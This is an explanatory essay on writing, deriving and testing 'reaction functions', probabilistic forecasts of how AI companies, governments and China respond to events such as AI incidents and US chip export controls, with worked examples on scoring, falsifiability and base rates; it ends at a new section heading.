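# Reaction functions for AI-relevant actors: how to specify, derive and test predictions of who will do what in response to which event

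## What a reaction function is

A reaction function is a rule that gives the probability of each response by a named actor, given a particular event, the circumstances at the time and a period in which the response must come. Suppose an AI company releases a model that beats its main rival's on widely followed tests. A reaction function for the rival might put the chance that it releases a new model of its own within 30 days at 60%. Or suppose an AI system contributes to a fatal accident that makes national news. A reaction function for the government might give a 70% chance that a minister announces an inquiry within 90 days, and a 10% chance that the government introduces a bill. (All these numbers are purely illustrative.)

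In symbols, the object is

P(response | trigger, circumstances, window)

where the vertical bar means "given". The trigger is the observable event that starts the clock, here the release or the accident. The response is an observable act by the actor, and the forecaster has to define it before the trigger occurs: "releases a new model" will do, "feels under pressure" will not. The window is the period after the trigger within which the response must occur to count. Some circumstances matter so much that the claim applies only if they hold, for example that a certain party is in office, or that the company already has a model in training. These are state conditions.

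Unlike an ordinary forecast, which covers one situation, a reaction function covers a range of them. It should also predict how an actor would respond if an accident killed a hundred people instead of one, or how a government that took office last month would respond. Doing nothing counts as a response and is often the most likely one.

### Springs, warships and interest rates

Economists have written rules of this kind since 1838, when Cournot's *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* described two spring owners who sell identical water in the same market. The price depends on their combined sales. Neither owner can set the other's output, so each picks the quantity that earns the most given what the other is selling.

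For example, if the price is 12 minus the total quantity sold and the water costs nothing to draw, an owner whose rival sells q units earns most by selling (12 − q)/2. If the rival sells 6 units, the owner's best response is to sell 3. The rival's best response to 3 is 4.5, the owner's best response to 4.5 is 3.75, and the two converge on 4 units each, a resting point that game theorists call an equilibrium. Cournot described the approach to it as "a series of reactions, constantly declining in amplitude". Economists still use the term in this sense. Giocoli (2008), in *Reaction curves*, defines a firm's reaction function as the set of its profit-maximising actions for each action a rival might choose. The function describes what a firm should do to maximise profit, which may differ from what real firms do.

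Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, dropped the maximising altogether. Richardson wanted to describe how hostile countries arm against each other, and wrote a pair of equations which Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives in this form:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's level changes. This rate rises with the rival's arms (ky), falls with the burden of that country's own arms (ax), and shifts by a constant g for standing grievances. The second equation does the same for the other country. The model includes no choices, and Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), he defended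 the approach by arguing that large groups behave more regularly than individuals, but conceded that it was a caricature.

The equations leave the meaning of their terms open. Smith points out that x could be military spending, warheads or even hostility, and that the coefficient a could stand for fatigue, the speed at which a country adjusts towards a desired level of arms, or bureaucratic inertia. This makes it hard to know what evidence would count against the model. Smith also mentions Britain's policy before the First World War of keeping a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, which was easier to check because anyone could count the ships. Even a pattern that fits well can stop fitting. Smith reports that spending by India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 had offered some of the better evidence for a stable Richardson-type process, but that the pattern seems to have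 broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear.

The best-known reaction function describes a central bank. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a formula for the short-term interest rate that the US Federal Reserve steers:

i = π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y + 2

In this rule, i is the interest rate, π is inflation over the previous four quarters, and y is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's real output exceeds its trend. The 2 inside the brackets is the inflation target of 2%, and the 2 at the end is the interest rate minus inflation when inflation is at its target and output is at its trend. With inflation at 3% and an output gap of 1%, the rule gives 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 6%. Because π appears twice, an extra percentage point of inflation raises the interest rate by 1.5 points.

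Taylor chose round coefficients for ease of discussion, though estimating them from data later became a field of its own. The formula still closely tracked the Federal Reserve's actual rate from 1987 to 1992. The one significant miss came in 1987, when the Fed cut rates in response to the stock market crash, a trigger the formula did not include. Taylor expected policymakers to use judgment in applying the rule rather than follow it mechanically.

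Investors soon began using the Taylor rule to make predictions. Asso, Kahn and Leeson (2010), in *The Taylor Rule and the Practice of Central Banking*, recount that by 1995 analysts at the bank Salomon Brothers were using it to predict the rest of that year's rate changes. A later paper, *Monetary Policy and Taylor Reaction Functions* (Masciandaro, 2026), treats the reaction function as the joint product of the business cycle, the central bank's governance and the preferences of the central bankers in charge. Because the function depends partly on who is in charge, there is good reason to include "while this person holds office" in a claim as a state condition.

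A central bank makes the same decision many times a year, and its response is a number, such as an interest rate. AI companies and governments mostly respond to rarer events with acts that either happen or do not, so a reaction function for them should give probabilities.

### What it is easy to mistake for a forecast

Taylor's formula served both as advice to the Federal Reserve and as a description of its behaviour. For those few years the two nearly coincided, but there is no general reason why they should. An actor's best response is the action that best serves its interests given what the others do. The rival AI company might do best to wait two months and release a more reliable model, but its managers might rush one out anyway because they hate being behind. A forecaster who predicts the best response assumes that the company sees its interests clearly and acts on them.

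A reaction function also differs from a published commitment, which is an actor's own statement of what it will do if a condition is met. Company safety policies contain many such commitments. Cournot's example of the two springs shows why a commitment is only evidence of what the actor will do. If both owners agreed to sell 3 units each, each would earn 18, compared with 16 when they compete. But an owner who expects the other to sell 3 can earn 20.25 by selling 4.5. Cournot concluded that the agreement could last only with "a formal engagement" behind it.

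Judging whether the trigger made a difference requires comparing the response rate with the baseline rate, which is how often the actor does the same thing in comparable periods without the trigger. The difference between the two rates is the lift. If the rival company releases a new model in 50% of ordinary 30-day periods and 60% of those that follow a trigger, the lift is ten percentage points, which is a small reaction.

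Even a large lift need not mean that the trigger caused the response. Smith notes that two countries' arms spending can rise together because each has a powerful arms industry at home, or because both are responding to a third country. It therefore helps to distinguish conditional forecasts from interventional ones. A conditional forecast, written P(Y | X), gives the probability of Y given that X occurs, without implying that X causes Y. An example is "if the government opens an inquiry into this company, there is a 40% chance that the company delays its next model". An interventional forecast, written P(Y | do(X)), gives the probability of Y if someone makes X happen, as in "if a court orders the government to open an inquiry, there is a 15% chance of a delay". The second probability could well be lower because governments tend to open inquiries into companies whose models already have faults,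 and those faults might have caused a delay by themselves.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, illustrates the gap with vitamin D. People with high levels of it are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. They are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin lowers the risk only a little, if at all. The conditional forecast is enough for someone who only wants to know what a company will do next, but an official deciding whether to open the inquiry needs the interventional one. The official can sometimes calculate it from ordinary conditional probabilities using rules called the do-calculus, but those rules require at least a partial model of what causes what (Hitchcock 2018, *Supplement to Causal Models*).

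People can also read forecasts about themselves and change their behavior in response. A forecast of rising Covid-19 cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which then prevents the rise. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct forecast may not exist in such a situation. It proposes conditioning on the variables through which the forecast affects the outcome, so that the forecaster gives one figure for cases with distancing and another for cases without.

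A reaction function predicts what an actor will do if a trigger occurs, which partly protects it from being made wrong by people who read it. Suppose a company reads that a serious accident would probably lead to a ban, and takes more care. The forecast has changed the chance of an accident, but the claim about how the government would respond still holds. Conditioning on the accident doesn't help if the minister reads the same forecast and decides to prove it wrong.

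Probability forecasts of any kind need to be scored once the outcome is known. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) dealt with weather forecasts, but the Brier score works just as well for forecasts of what ministers will do. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

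### Whose reactions

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, maps the actors in AI from chip manufacturers to end users. The most important here are developers, chip suppliers, executives and legislatures, courts, and investors. There is little direct evidence on how regularly each of them behaves, so some of what follows is inferred from how they work.

Developers release products often and watch each other closely, which gives a forecaster plenty of triggers to learn from. But a handful of executives can reverse a company's course in a week, and Richardson's point about large groups does not apply to so few people. Some experimental evidence suggests that racing produces patterns of behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Their choices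 depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who lagged leaned more towards Unsafe. A small set of conditional strategies reproduced the behaviour. The participants were playing a game and had no company at stake, but the result does suggest that the circumstances in any claim about a developer should include whether it is behind.

Chip suppliers should be steadier, because they plan production far ahead and export law limits who they can sell to. They have freedom mostly in design. For example, a supplier facing a ban on chips above some performance level can build one that falls just below it.

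A president or minister can act within days, but the response depends heavily on who holds the office. A legislature needs many votes to act, so "no new law within 90 days" is a safe prediction after almost any event, but the exceptions are hard to predict. The size of the harm may be a poor guide to the response. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that grades possible AI disasters by whether they would prompt action, observes that Covid-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet societies have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. Public attention might predict responses better. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* found that the most enthusiastic period of AI journalism coincided with the sharpest acceleration in regulation, but its statistical tests could not determine whether attention drives regulation or both are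 rising together.

Courts are formally the most rule-bound of these actors. A court acts only when someone brings a case, chooses from a few possible rulings, and has to justify its choice by statute and precedent. The date of a ruling is much harder to predict, and so is its direction when the law is new or the judges are divided.

Investors respond within minutes, and share prices record the response exactly, so predictions about them are easy to score. Their reactions are very hard to predict, though, because anyone who spots a regular reaction can trade on it, and the trading changes the reaction. As *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) puts it, "the act of using information is itself a market event". Predicting that a share price will move a lot after an announcement is therefore more promising than predicting which way it will move.

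People who study AI governance already use some of what is needed to write a reaction function. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, surveys the key actors and draws lessons from abstract models, wargames and historical cases. But no established literature applies the term "reaction function" to AI actors, and no standard protocol exists for writing one. Anyone who wants a method has to assemble it from economics, political science and forecasting research.

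## Writing a claim that can fail

No outcome could disprove the claim that "the government will step in after a serious AI incident." If an AI system contributes to ten deaths and ministers only express regret, the author can reply that the incident was not serious enough, that expressing regret counts as stepping in, or that the government has not finished responding. To turn the claim into a reaction function, the author has to make eight decisions and write them all down before an incident occurs. The thresholds and probabilities in the following example are illustrative.

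### Eight decisions

The first step is to name an actor who can take the decision, which here will be the President. In the United States "the government" could mean the President, Congress or any federal agency, so a claim about it comes true if any of them does anything.

The trigger needs a public record that gives it a date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends concrete triggers with observable indicators, but one of its examples is AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Outsiders could hardly date that event, because the companies hold the figures. For an incident, news reports work better than an official finding, because investigators can take a year to publish one and by then the President will have reacted or moved on. The clock can start once both Reuters and the Associated Press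 have reported that at least ten people died in one event in the United States and that an AI system contributed. A later correction does not cancel the trigger, because the President reacts to what people believe at the time.

It helps to imagine events that the wording would wrongly count or wrongly exclude, as the question writers for *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) routinely did. The crash of a coach with lane-keeping software would fire this trigger, although few people would call it an AI incident. A cyberattack by AI agents that blacks out a city without killing anyone would not fire it. The author can exclude driver-assistance systems in a few words, and can either accept missing the blackout or write a second claim to cover it.

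Wording the response loosely can cost bettors money. In January 2026 US special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Quartz reported that traders on the prediction market Polymarket had wagered more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela that year. The contract required that the US military "commences a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Polymarket ruled that a raid to capture one man did not qualify, even though President Trump had said that the United States would "run" the country. The contract depended on what the offensive was intended to do, which observers can dispute indefinitely. It also left the verdict to "a consensus of credible sources", as quoted by Slashdot, without naming any.

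A claim is easier to check if it predicts a signature rather than an intention. In the example, the response is that the President signs an executive order requiring a federal agency to investigate, test or restrict AI systems. Speeches, voluntary agreements with companies, appeals to Congress and orders that only commission a report do not count. The order does not have to mention the incident. If it had to, the baseline rate would be zero by definition, and every qualifying order after an incident would look like lift, even one the President was going to sign anyway.

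The window's length should depend on how fast the actor works. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them a few months later. Some questions were about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and the answer was almost always no. A President can act faster than a large institution, so 90 days is a fair test here. A second incident inside the window counts as part of the first, so that one order cannot score as two successes.

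State conditions should be few, because each one rules out some triggers. Anyone should be able to check them on the day. Here it is enough that the same President holds office throughout the window and that the White House had not already announced an order of this kind when the trigger occurred.

The author then puts numbers on the claim. "Will step in" suggests near certainty, but when pressed for a figure, the author might settle on 80%. To find the baseline, the author takes earlier 90-day periods that met the same conditions but had no such incident, and counts how many included a qualifying order. If four out of ten did, the baseline rate is 40% and the lift is 40 percentage points.

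The claim also needs a source that can settle it, especially one that can show that nothing happened. Bosse and colleagues found this hard. One of their questions asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, and the AI agents got it wrong because a lack of news reports did not mean that there were no new names. Executive orders are easier to check because the *Federal Register*, the US government's daily journal, publishes them. The author should also name a backup source in case data are missing. A forecaster who checked 100 of the questions by hand found three with no valid answer, all because the necessary data were missing. In one case, a government shutdown had stopped their collection. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions have no valid answer, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a leading forecasting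 platform where people write the questions.

The last decision is what result would make the author drop the claim, and it takes some arithmetic.

### What counts against 80%

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be refutable. A single black swan is enough to refute "all swans are white". An 80% forecast is harder to refute because it allows for a miss one time in five.

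A miss can still favour one forecaster over another. Suppose a rival thinks that incidents make no difference to the President, and so keeps the chance of an order at the baseline of 40% after an incident, while the author puts it at 80%. If no order follows, the rival had given that outcome a 60% chance and the author 20%, so the miss favours the rival by 3 to 1. Three misses favour the rival by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1 if the cases are independent. An order favours the author by only 2 to 1 (80% against 40%), so one hit and one miss leave the rival ahead by 3 to 2.

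The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo points out in *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2019) that a comparison like this does not falsify anything, because both forecasters could be wrong. If the President almost never signs such orders, the rival's 40% will look better than 80% and still be far too high. To refute a probability, people need a rule for when to reject it, and they must show that the rule is rarely wrong.

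One possible rule is to drop the claim if the first three triggers all pass without a response. If the claimed 80% rate is right, this will happen only 0.8% of the time, so the rule will seldom discard a correct claim. But if the true rate is 40%, three misses in a row will happen just 22% of the time, and the false claim will survive the other 78%. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, holds that a conjecture has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false, and this rule does not meet that standard. A stricter rule, which drops the claim after two misses in the first three triggers, would catch the false claim 65% of the time but discard a correct one 10% of the time. Reducing both kinds of error requires more triggers.

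With the stricter rule, the finished claim looks like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Actor | The President of the United States |
| Trigger | Reuters and the Associated Press have both reported that at least ten people died in one event in the United States and that an AI system, other than driver assistance, contributed |
| Response | The President signs an executive order that requires a federal agency to investigate, test or restrict AI systems |
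| What does not count | Speeches, voluntary agreements, appeals to Congress, orders that only commission a report |
| Window | 90 days from the later of the two reports; further incidents in that time do not restart it |
| State conditions | The same President holds office throughout; the White House had not announced such an order before the trigger |
| Probability | 80%, against a baseline rate of 40% |
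| Settling source | The *Federal Register*, with the White House website as backup; a referee named in advance rules on borderline cases |
| Reason to drop it | No response to at least two of the first three triggers |

A miss is much weaker evidence against a forecast that gave the response a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a ban on some class of AI systems a 10% chance, against a baseline of 2%. If no ban follows, that is almost no evidence against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance, compared with 98% for the baseline. Only an actual ban would clearly separate the two, favoring the forecast by 5 to 1. Someone who expects a drastic but improbable response should therefore also write a claim about a milder, more likely one, because a few misses would be strong evidence against it.

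### How claims escape

The simplest way for a claim to avoid failing is to have a trigger that never occurs. "If an AI system seizes control of the power grid, the President will nationalise its developer" may be true, but its author might never find out, and should get no credit for it while it remains untested. Even the ten-death trigger might not occur for years. A companion claim with a threshold of one death could probably be tested sooner.

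A claim also cannot fail if its author judges the trigger after seeing the response. If an incident counts as "serious" only when the government reacts to it, the claim that governments react to serious incidents will always be true. The overlap between trigger and response can be less obvious, for example if the trigger is "a national crisis over AI" and journalists use the word "crisis" mainly when the President takes emergency measures. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, a blog post on how to choose informative questions, rules out conditions that share measurement criteria with the outcome.

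A claim is also hard to prove wrong if any of a long list of responses would count as success. Suppose the author names ten things the government might do, each with a 20% chance of happening in any 90-day period whether or not there is an incident. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The claim that the government will "respond in some way" would then look well supported even if incidents had no effect.

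A claim without a deadline also becomes more likely to come true as time passes. With a baseline of 40% per 90 days, the chance of at least one qualifying order within about two years is 98%, so a prediction that the President will act "eventually" is nearly certain to be right.

Adding an exception after a prediction fails is the hardest escape to resist, because the exception is often reasonable. For example, a war may have broken out the week after the incident, leaving the President no time for AI. Mayo notes that Popper regarded astrology as falsifiable, and that a practice is unscientific when its practitioners cling to theories that have failed. Rubin (2025) makes a related point about preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan of analysis before they see the data. If they may depart from the plan whenever the data seem to justify it, nobody knows how many departures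 they would make over many repetitions, or therefore how often the procedure would go wrong. This applies even to departures that improve the analysis.

An author who learns something from the war can write a new version of the claim that adds "no major war" to its state conditions. The old claim's miss still counts, and the new version starts with no track record.

### Would the US government lead the project?

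Researchers can define their terms carefully and still end up without a reaction function. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The organisers asked them for the probability that a "USG-led" (US government-led) project builds and acquires the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming someone in the United States develops it by the end of 2035. Participants answered alone, then read each other's forecasts and reasons, looked at data on past technologies, discussed the question and revised their answers.

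The average answer was 34%, with the forecasters averaging 28% and the policy experts 40%. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. On average, these ranges ran from 11% to 61%. The discussion changed little, and participants' initial forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones.

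The definition of the response is very good, and one this detailed might have prevented Polymarket's dispute about Venezuela. A project counts as USG-led only if the government both decides whether and when to start or stop developing the model and acquires the finished model, so that it can decide how to deploy it. The organisers also described near misses. If the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and has the power to halt it, but lets the company finish and deploy the model itself, the project does not count, because the government never acquires the model. Nor does it count if a law makes companies hand over a copy of certain models after training, because the government did not control the development. If a company signs a contract willingly and the government later forces it to prioritise that contract, the organisers still treat it as a contract rather than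 compulsion.

The choice of actor is weaker because "US government" here includes the President, Congress and every federal agency, so the forecast is hard to derive from any one actor's habits or incentives.

The main problem is that the trigger, a system that speeds up research tenfold, is hard to verify. In principle, a trial would settle it. Some research teams would work for ten weeks without any AI released after 2022, others would work for one week with the new system, and judges would compare the results without knowing which were which. The organisers concede that nobody may ever run this trial, in which case a panel of experts would decide by subjective judgement. Two panels could easily disagree about which system was the first to qualify.

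Even a perfect measurement would not help, because the government decides whether to lead the project before the system arrives, so the arrival cannot trigger that decision. The 34% is a conditional forecast of who will have been in charge, and it does not indicate what would make the government take charge.

Some of the participants' reasons would make better triggers. Five participants thought the government would be more likely to compel a company to build the system if a military adversary developed very advanced capabilities. In a reaction function based on that reason, the trigger might be a public statement by a US intelligence agency that a Chinese system outperforms the best American one. The response might be that the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, on an AI developer within 180 days.

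The workshop's question will also do little to settle which group was right. A government-led project would favour the experts over the forecasters by 40 to 28, or about 1.4 to 1, and any other outcome would favour the forecasters by 72 to 60, or 1.2 to 1. A set of claims with triggers that occur every few months would show much sooner which group was right.

### Choosing triggers worth writing about

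Defining a trigger precisely is wasted effort if the event is too unlikely or would hardly change what the actor does. McCaslin and colleagues, mostly at the Forecasting Research Institute, developed a method they call conditional trees for finding events that are both likely and important enough.

They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then named events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would greatly change this estimate. They turned the answers into 75 questions with exact criteria. For instance, "AI takes away people's power through administrative systems" became a list of thresholds, one of which is that AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for more than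 a year. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of the probability of extinction. A question has a high "value of information" if the expected change is large.

For reaction functions, the response takes the place of extinction. Molly gives a formula that does the weighing, called mutual information:

I = Σ P(u, c) log₂ [ P(u, c) / (P(u) P(c)) ]

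Here c stands for whether the trigger occurs and u for whether the response does, and the sum runs over the four combinations. The fraction compares the probability of each combination with what it would be if trigger and response were independent. If they are independent, I is zero. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit, which is bits for base 2.

In the example of the President's executive order, the baseline probability is 40%. Suppose that an incident with ten deaths has a 2% chance of happening in the coming quarter and would raise the probability of an order to 80%. An incident with one death has a 50% chance and would raise it to only 60%. By the formula, which measures only association, the first trigger is worth about 0.009 bits and the second about 0.029, three times as much, although the second raises the probability of an order by half as much. A planner might still want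 the ten-death claim because so much would be at stake, but an author who wants to learn how this President reacts should begin with the smaller incident.

McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with the AI questions that had the most forecasters on two public platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven but not statistically significant.

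The factor of nine deserves little weight. It rests on the judgements of eight people, who spent no more than a minute on each question. The platforms had not tried to write questions that bear on extinction, so their questions were a weak baseline. The scores measure how much the superforecasters *expect* to change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions start to resolve in 2030. The more modest finding, that asking experts what would change their minds produces better questions than choosing popular ones, is easier to believe.

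A trigger's meaning can also depend heavily on its wording. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems took away people's power in the way described above than if they did not. One reader found this odd, since such a warning might frighten governments into action. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each event, and that a similar group in another of its studies expected the risk to fall after warnings that killed many people or did great damage. The experts may have expected governments to react to deaths but not to frozen bank accounts. An author who wrote "after an AI warning shot" would have merged two triggers that moved the experts' risk estimates in opposite directions.

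The full procedure is also slow, since producing the 75 questions took more than 20 interviews. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. For a reaction function, a researcher would interview people who know the actor well, such as former White House staff for the President, and ask them which event in the next year would most change what they expect the actor to do.

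## Deriving the response from past behaviour

Once a claim has a trigger, it needs a probability, and the most direct source for one is the actor's own record. Memory is a poor guide to that record, because people remember that Beijing cut off gallium exports to the United States the day after an American chip rule but forget the rule that drew only an angry statement. A written log corrects for this if its author decides which events to include before looking at what followed them.

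### How to build a log

An inclusion rule defines which events count as triggers. For American chip controls, a trigger might be any new regulation that makes it harder for Chinese companies to get advanced chips or the equipment for making them, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule would exclude blacklistings of named companies, letters to single firms, clarifications of old rules and loosenings.

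Each exclusion changes the count. In December 2022 the US blacklisted 36 Chinese companies (Free Malaysia Today, *The US-China chip war in dates*, 2025), and a log that included blacklistings would have to add that and many similar events. The guidance that BIS issued on 31 May 2026 is harder to classify. It confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says this resolved an ambiguity in an existing rule, whereas Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, describes it as a move to close a loophole. Under the rule above, it counts as a clarification and is excluded.

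Every event that meets the rule goes into the log, including those that drew no response. An author who works backwards from news stories about Chinese retaliation will find only triggers that led to retaliation, and will therefore calculate a response rate of 100%.

The author then defines the response as China's Ministry of Commerce announcing, within 30 days, a new restriction on exports of named goods. Protests, threats and sanctions on individual firms do not count, and the announcement need not mention the American rule. The log also records the delay in days. The one state condition is that the US president who issued the rule must still be in office when the 30 days end, because Beijing may otherwise prefer to wait and see what a successor does.

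A second person should code the same events from the same documents without seeing the first person's answers. This matters more for a log of past events than for a forecast, because whoever drafts the rule usually knows how the best-known cases turned out and can word it to fit them without noticing. Where the two coders disagree, the author can tighten the rule's wording or report the result under both codings.

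On 5 August 2026, Beijing tightened export controls on drones and barred six US entities from doing business in China. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) lists the ministry's reasons as American restrictions on telecoms operators, drones, routers, submarine cables and robotics, mostly from the US Federal Communications Commission. These countermeasures therefore belong in the baseline, but a coder with no fixed window might pair them with the May guidance on chips, issued 66 days earlier.

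### Chip controls and China's replies

A short log from October 2022 to early December 2026 looks like this:

| US rule | What it did | China's response within 30 days | Delay | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment | Protest only | – | No |
| 17 October 2023 | Extended the controls to lower-performing chips | Export permits for graphite | 3 days | Yes, disputed |
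| 2 December 2024 | Added 24 types of equipment and high-bandwidth memory | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | 1 day | Yes |
| 13 January 2025 | "AI Diffusion" rule on chip exports worldwide | – | – | Fails the state condition |
| 29 September 2025 | "Affiliates Rule": extended blacklisting to companies at least half-owned by a listed one | Controls on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials | 10 days | Yes |
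| 16 November 2026 | Licences for top chips sent to five more countries, to stop Chinese firms renting them there | Threat of countermeasures | – | Open until 16 December |

The dates for the first three rules come from BIS publications: *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) and *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). Some of the later dates come from law firms and news reports, so a second coder should check those first.

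Beijing's ban of 3 December 2024 is both the fastest reply and the best documented. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the ban took effect on the day it was published. Officials are unlikely to have drafted it overnight, so Beijing probably had it ready and was waiting for an occasion. The American rule may therefore explain the ban's date better than its existence. The ban was also reversible, which a log that recorded only the initial response would miss. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, gives 9 November 2025 as the day the ban ended, and the same database describes that step as a temporary suspension.

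The National Day holiday explains the delay in autumn 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* (2025) points out that the ministry issued its seven announcements on the first working day after the holiday. The larger doubt is whether this entry belongs at all, since the Affiliates Rule applied to blacklisted companies in every industry and a narrow reading of "chip control" would exclude it.

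Of these entries, coders are most likely to disagree about the graphite permits of October 2023. The permits came three days after the American rule, and most people would call them retaliation. However, the ministry said they did not target any country (Wang, 2023, *Export measures for graphite products do not target specific countries*), and officially they adjusted existing temporary controls. They count under the wording above because the announcement put new goods on the control list and did not need to mention the trigger, but a coder who considers motive could reasonably exclude them.

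The AI Diffusion rule came out a week before President Biden left office, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. If the rule had counted, it would have been hard to decide whether China had responded to it. China restricted exports of tungsten and four other metals on 4 February 2025, 22 days after the rule came out, but it did so in reply to new US tariffs.

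A forecaster should log the loosening of controls separately from their tightening. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China and began reviewing applications case by case. China then blocked the chips at customs, according to a calendar of export controls by the Japanese firm TIMEWELL (2026). A forecaster who assumed that China wants any technology the US withholds would not have predicted this.

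### From counts to a probability

Four triggers in the log count and have closed windows, and three of them drew a response. The raw rate is 75%, but four cases are far too few to take that at face value. One standard method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every response rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely before anyone looks at the log. After s responses to n triggers, the average estimate of the rate is

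(s + 1)/(n + 2)

which here is 4/6, or 67%. The 95% interval, the range that contains the true rate with 95% probability given the prior and the data, runs from about 28% to 95%.

With three responses to four triggers, the probability that the true rate lies below x is 5x⁴ − 4x⁵. That gives an 81% chance that China responds to major chip controls more often than not, a 26% chance that it does so more than 80% of the time, and a 9% chance that it does so less than 40% of the time. An author can therefore say that China usually answers a major chip control with an export restriction, but four triggers are too few to tell whether the rate is 60% or 85%. With 30 responses to 40 triggers, the interval would shrink to roughly 60 to 86%.

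The lift is better supported than the rate itself. Between October 2022 and mid-November 2026, about 45 periods of 30 days fall outside the windows of these triggers. At least four of them contain a new Chinese export restriction, which gives a baseline of about 9%. These restrictions covered gallium and germanium in July 2023 and antimony in August 2024, both listed by Global Trade Alert, then rare earths in April 2025 and drones in August 2026. A fuller search would raise the baseline, but even 25% would be below the interval.

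The estimate is sensitive to decisions that look minor:

| Change to the log | Responses / triggers | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| As coded | 3 / 4 | 67% |
| Graphite does not count | 2 / 4 | 50% |
| Affiliates Rule is not a chip control | 2 / 3 | 60% |
| AI Diffusion rule counts, with the February 2025 metals as the response | 4 / 5 | 71% |
| Two minor rules turn up that drew no response | 3 / 6 | 50% |

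The last row describes a real possibility. Rules that provoked retaliation are easy to find, but a thorough search of the *Federal Register* might turn up less publicised ones that provoked none.

A uniform prior assumes a 50% response rate, which is high for a drastic act. A forecaster who started at 10%, and gave that prior the weight of ten earlier cases, would end at (1 + 3)/(10 + 4), or 29%. With so few triggers, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, so the claim should state it.

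The method also assumes that the rate has stayed the same since 2022. The only entry without retaliation is the oldest, and China may have become more willing to retaliate since then. Without that entry, the count is three out of three and the mean is 80%. Statistical tests for such a change exist, but they need far more data than this.

The rule that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 is the first chance to test the log on a case it does not include. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the ministry said the next day that China would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead. The ministry announced none, so by the definition above this was a threat and not yet a response. The log gives a 67% chance of a new export restriction by 16 December. All three earlier responses came within ten days,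 so a forecaster who had seen no response after two weeks should have lowered the estimate well below 67%. A response would raise the mean for the next trigger to 71%, and no response would lower it to 57%.

### The Taco count

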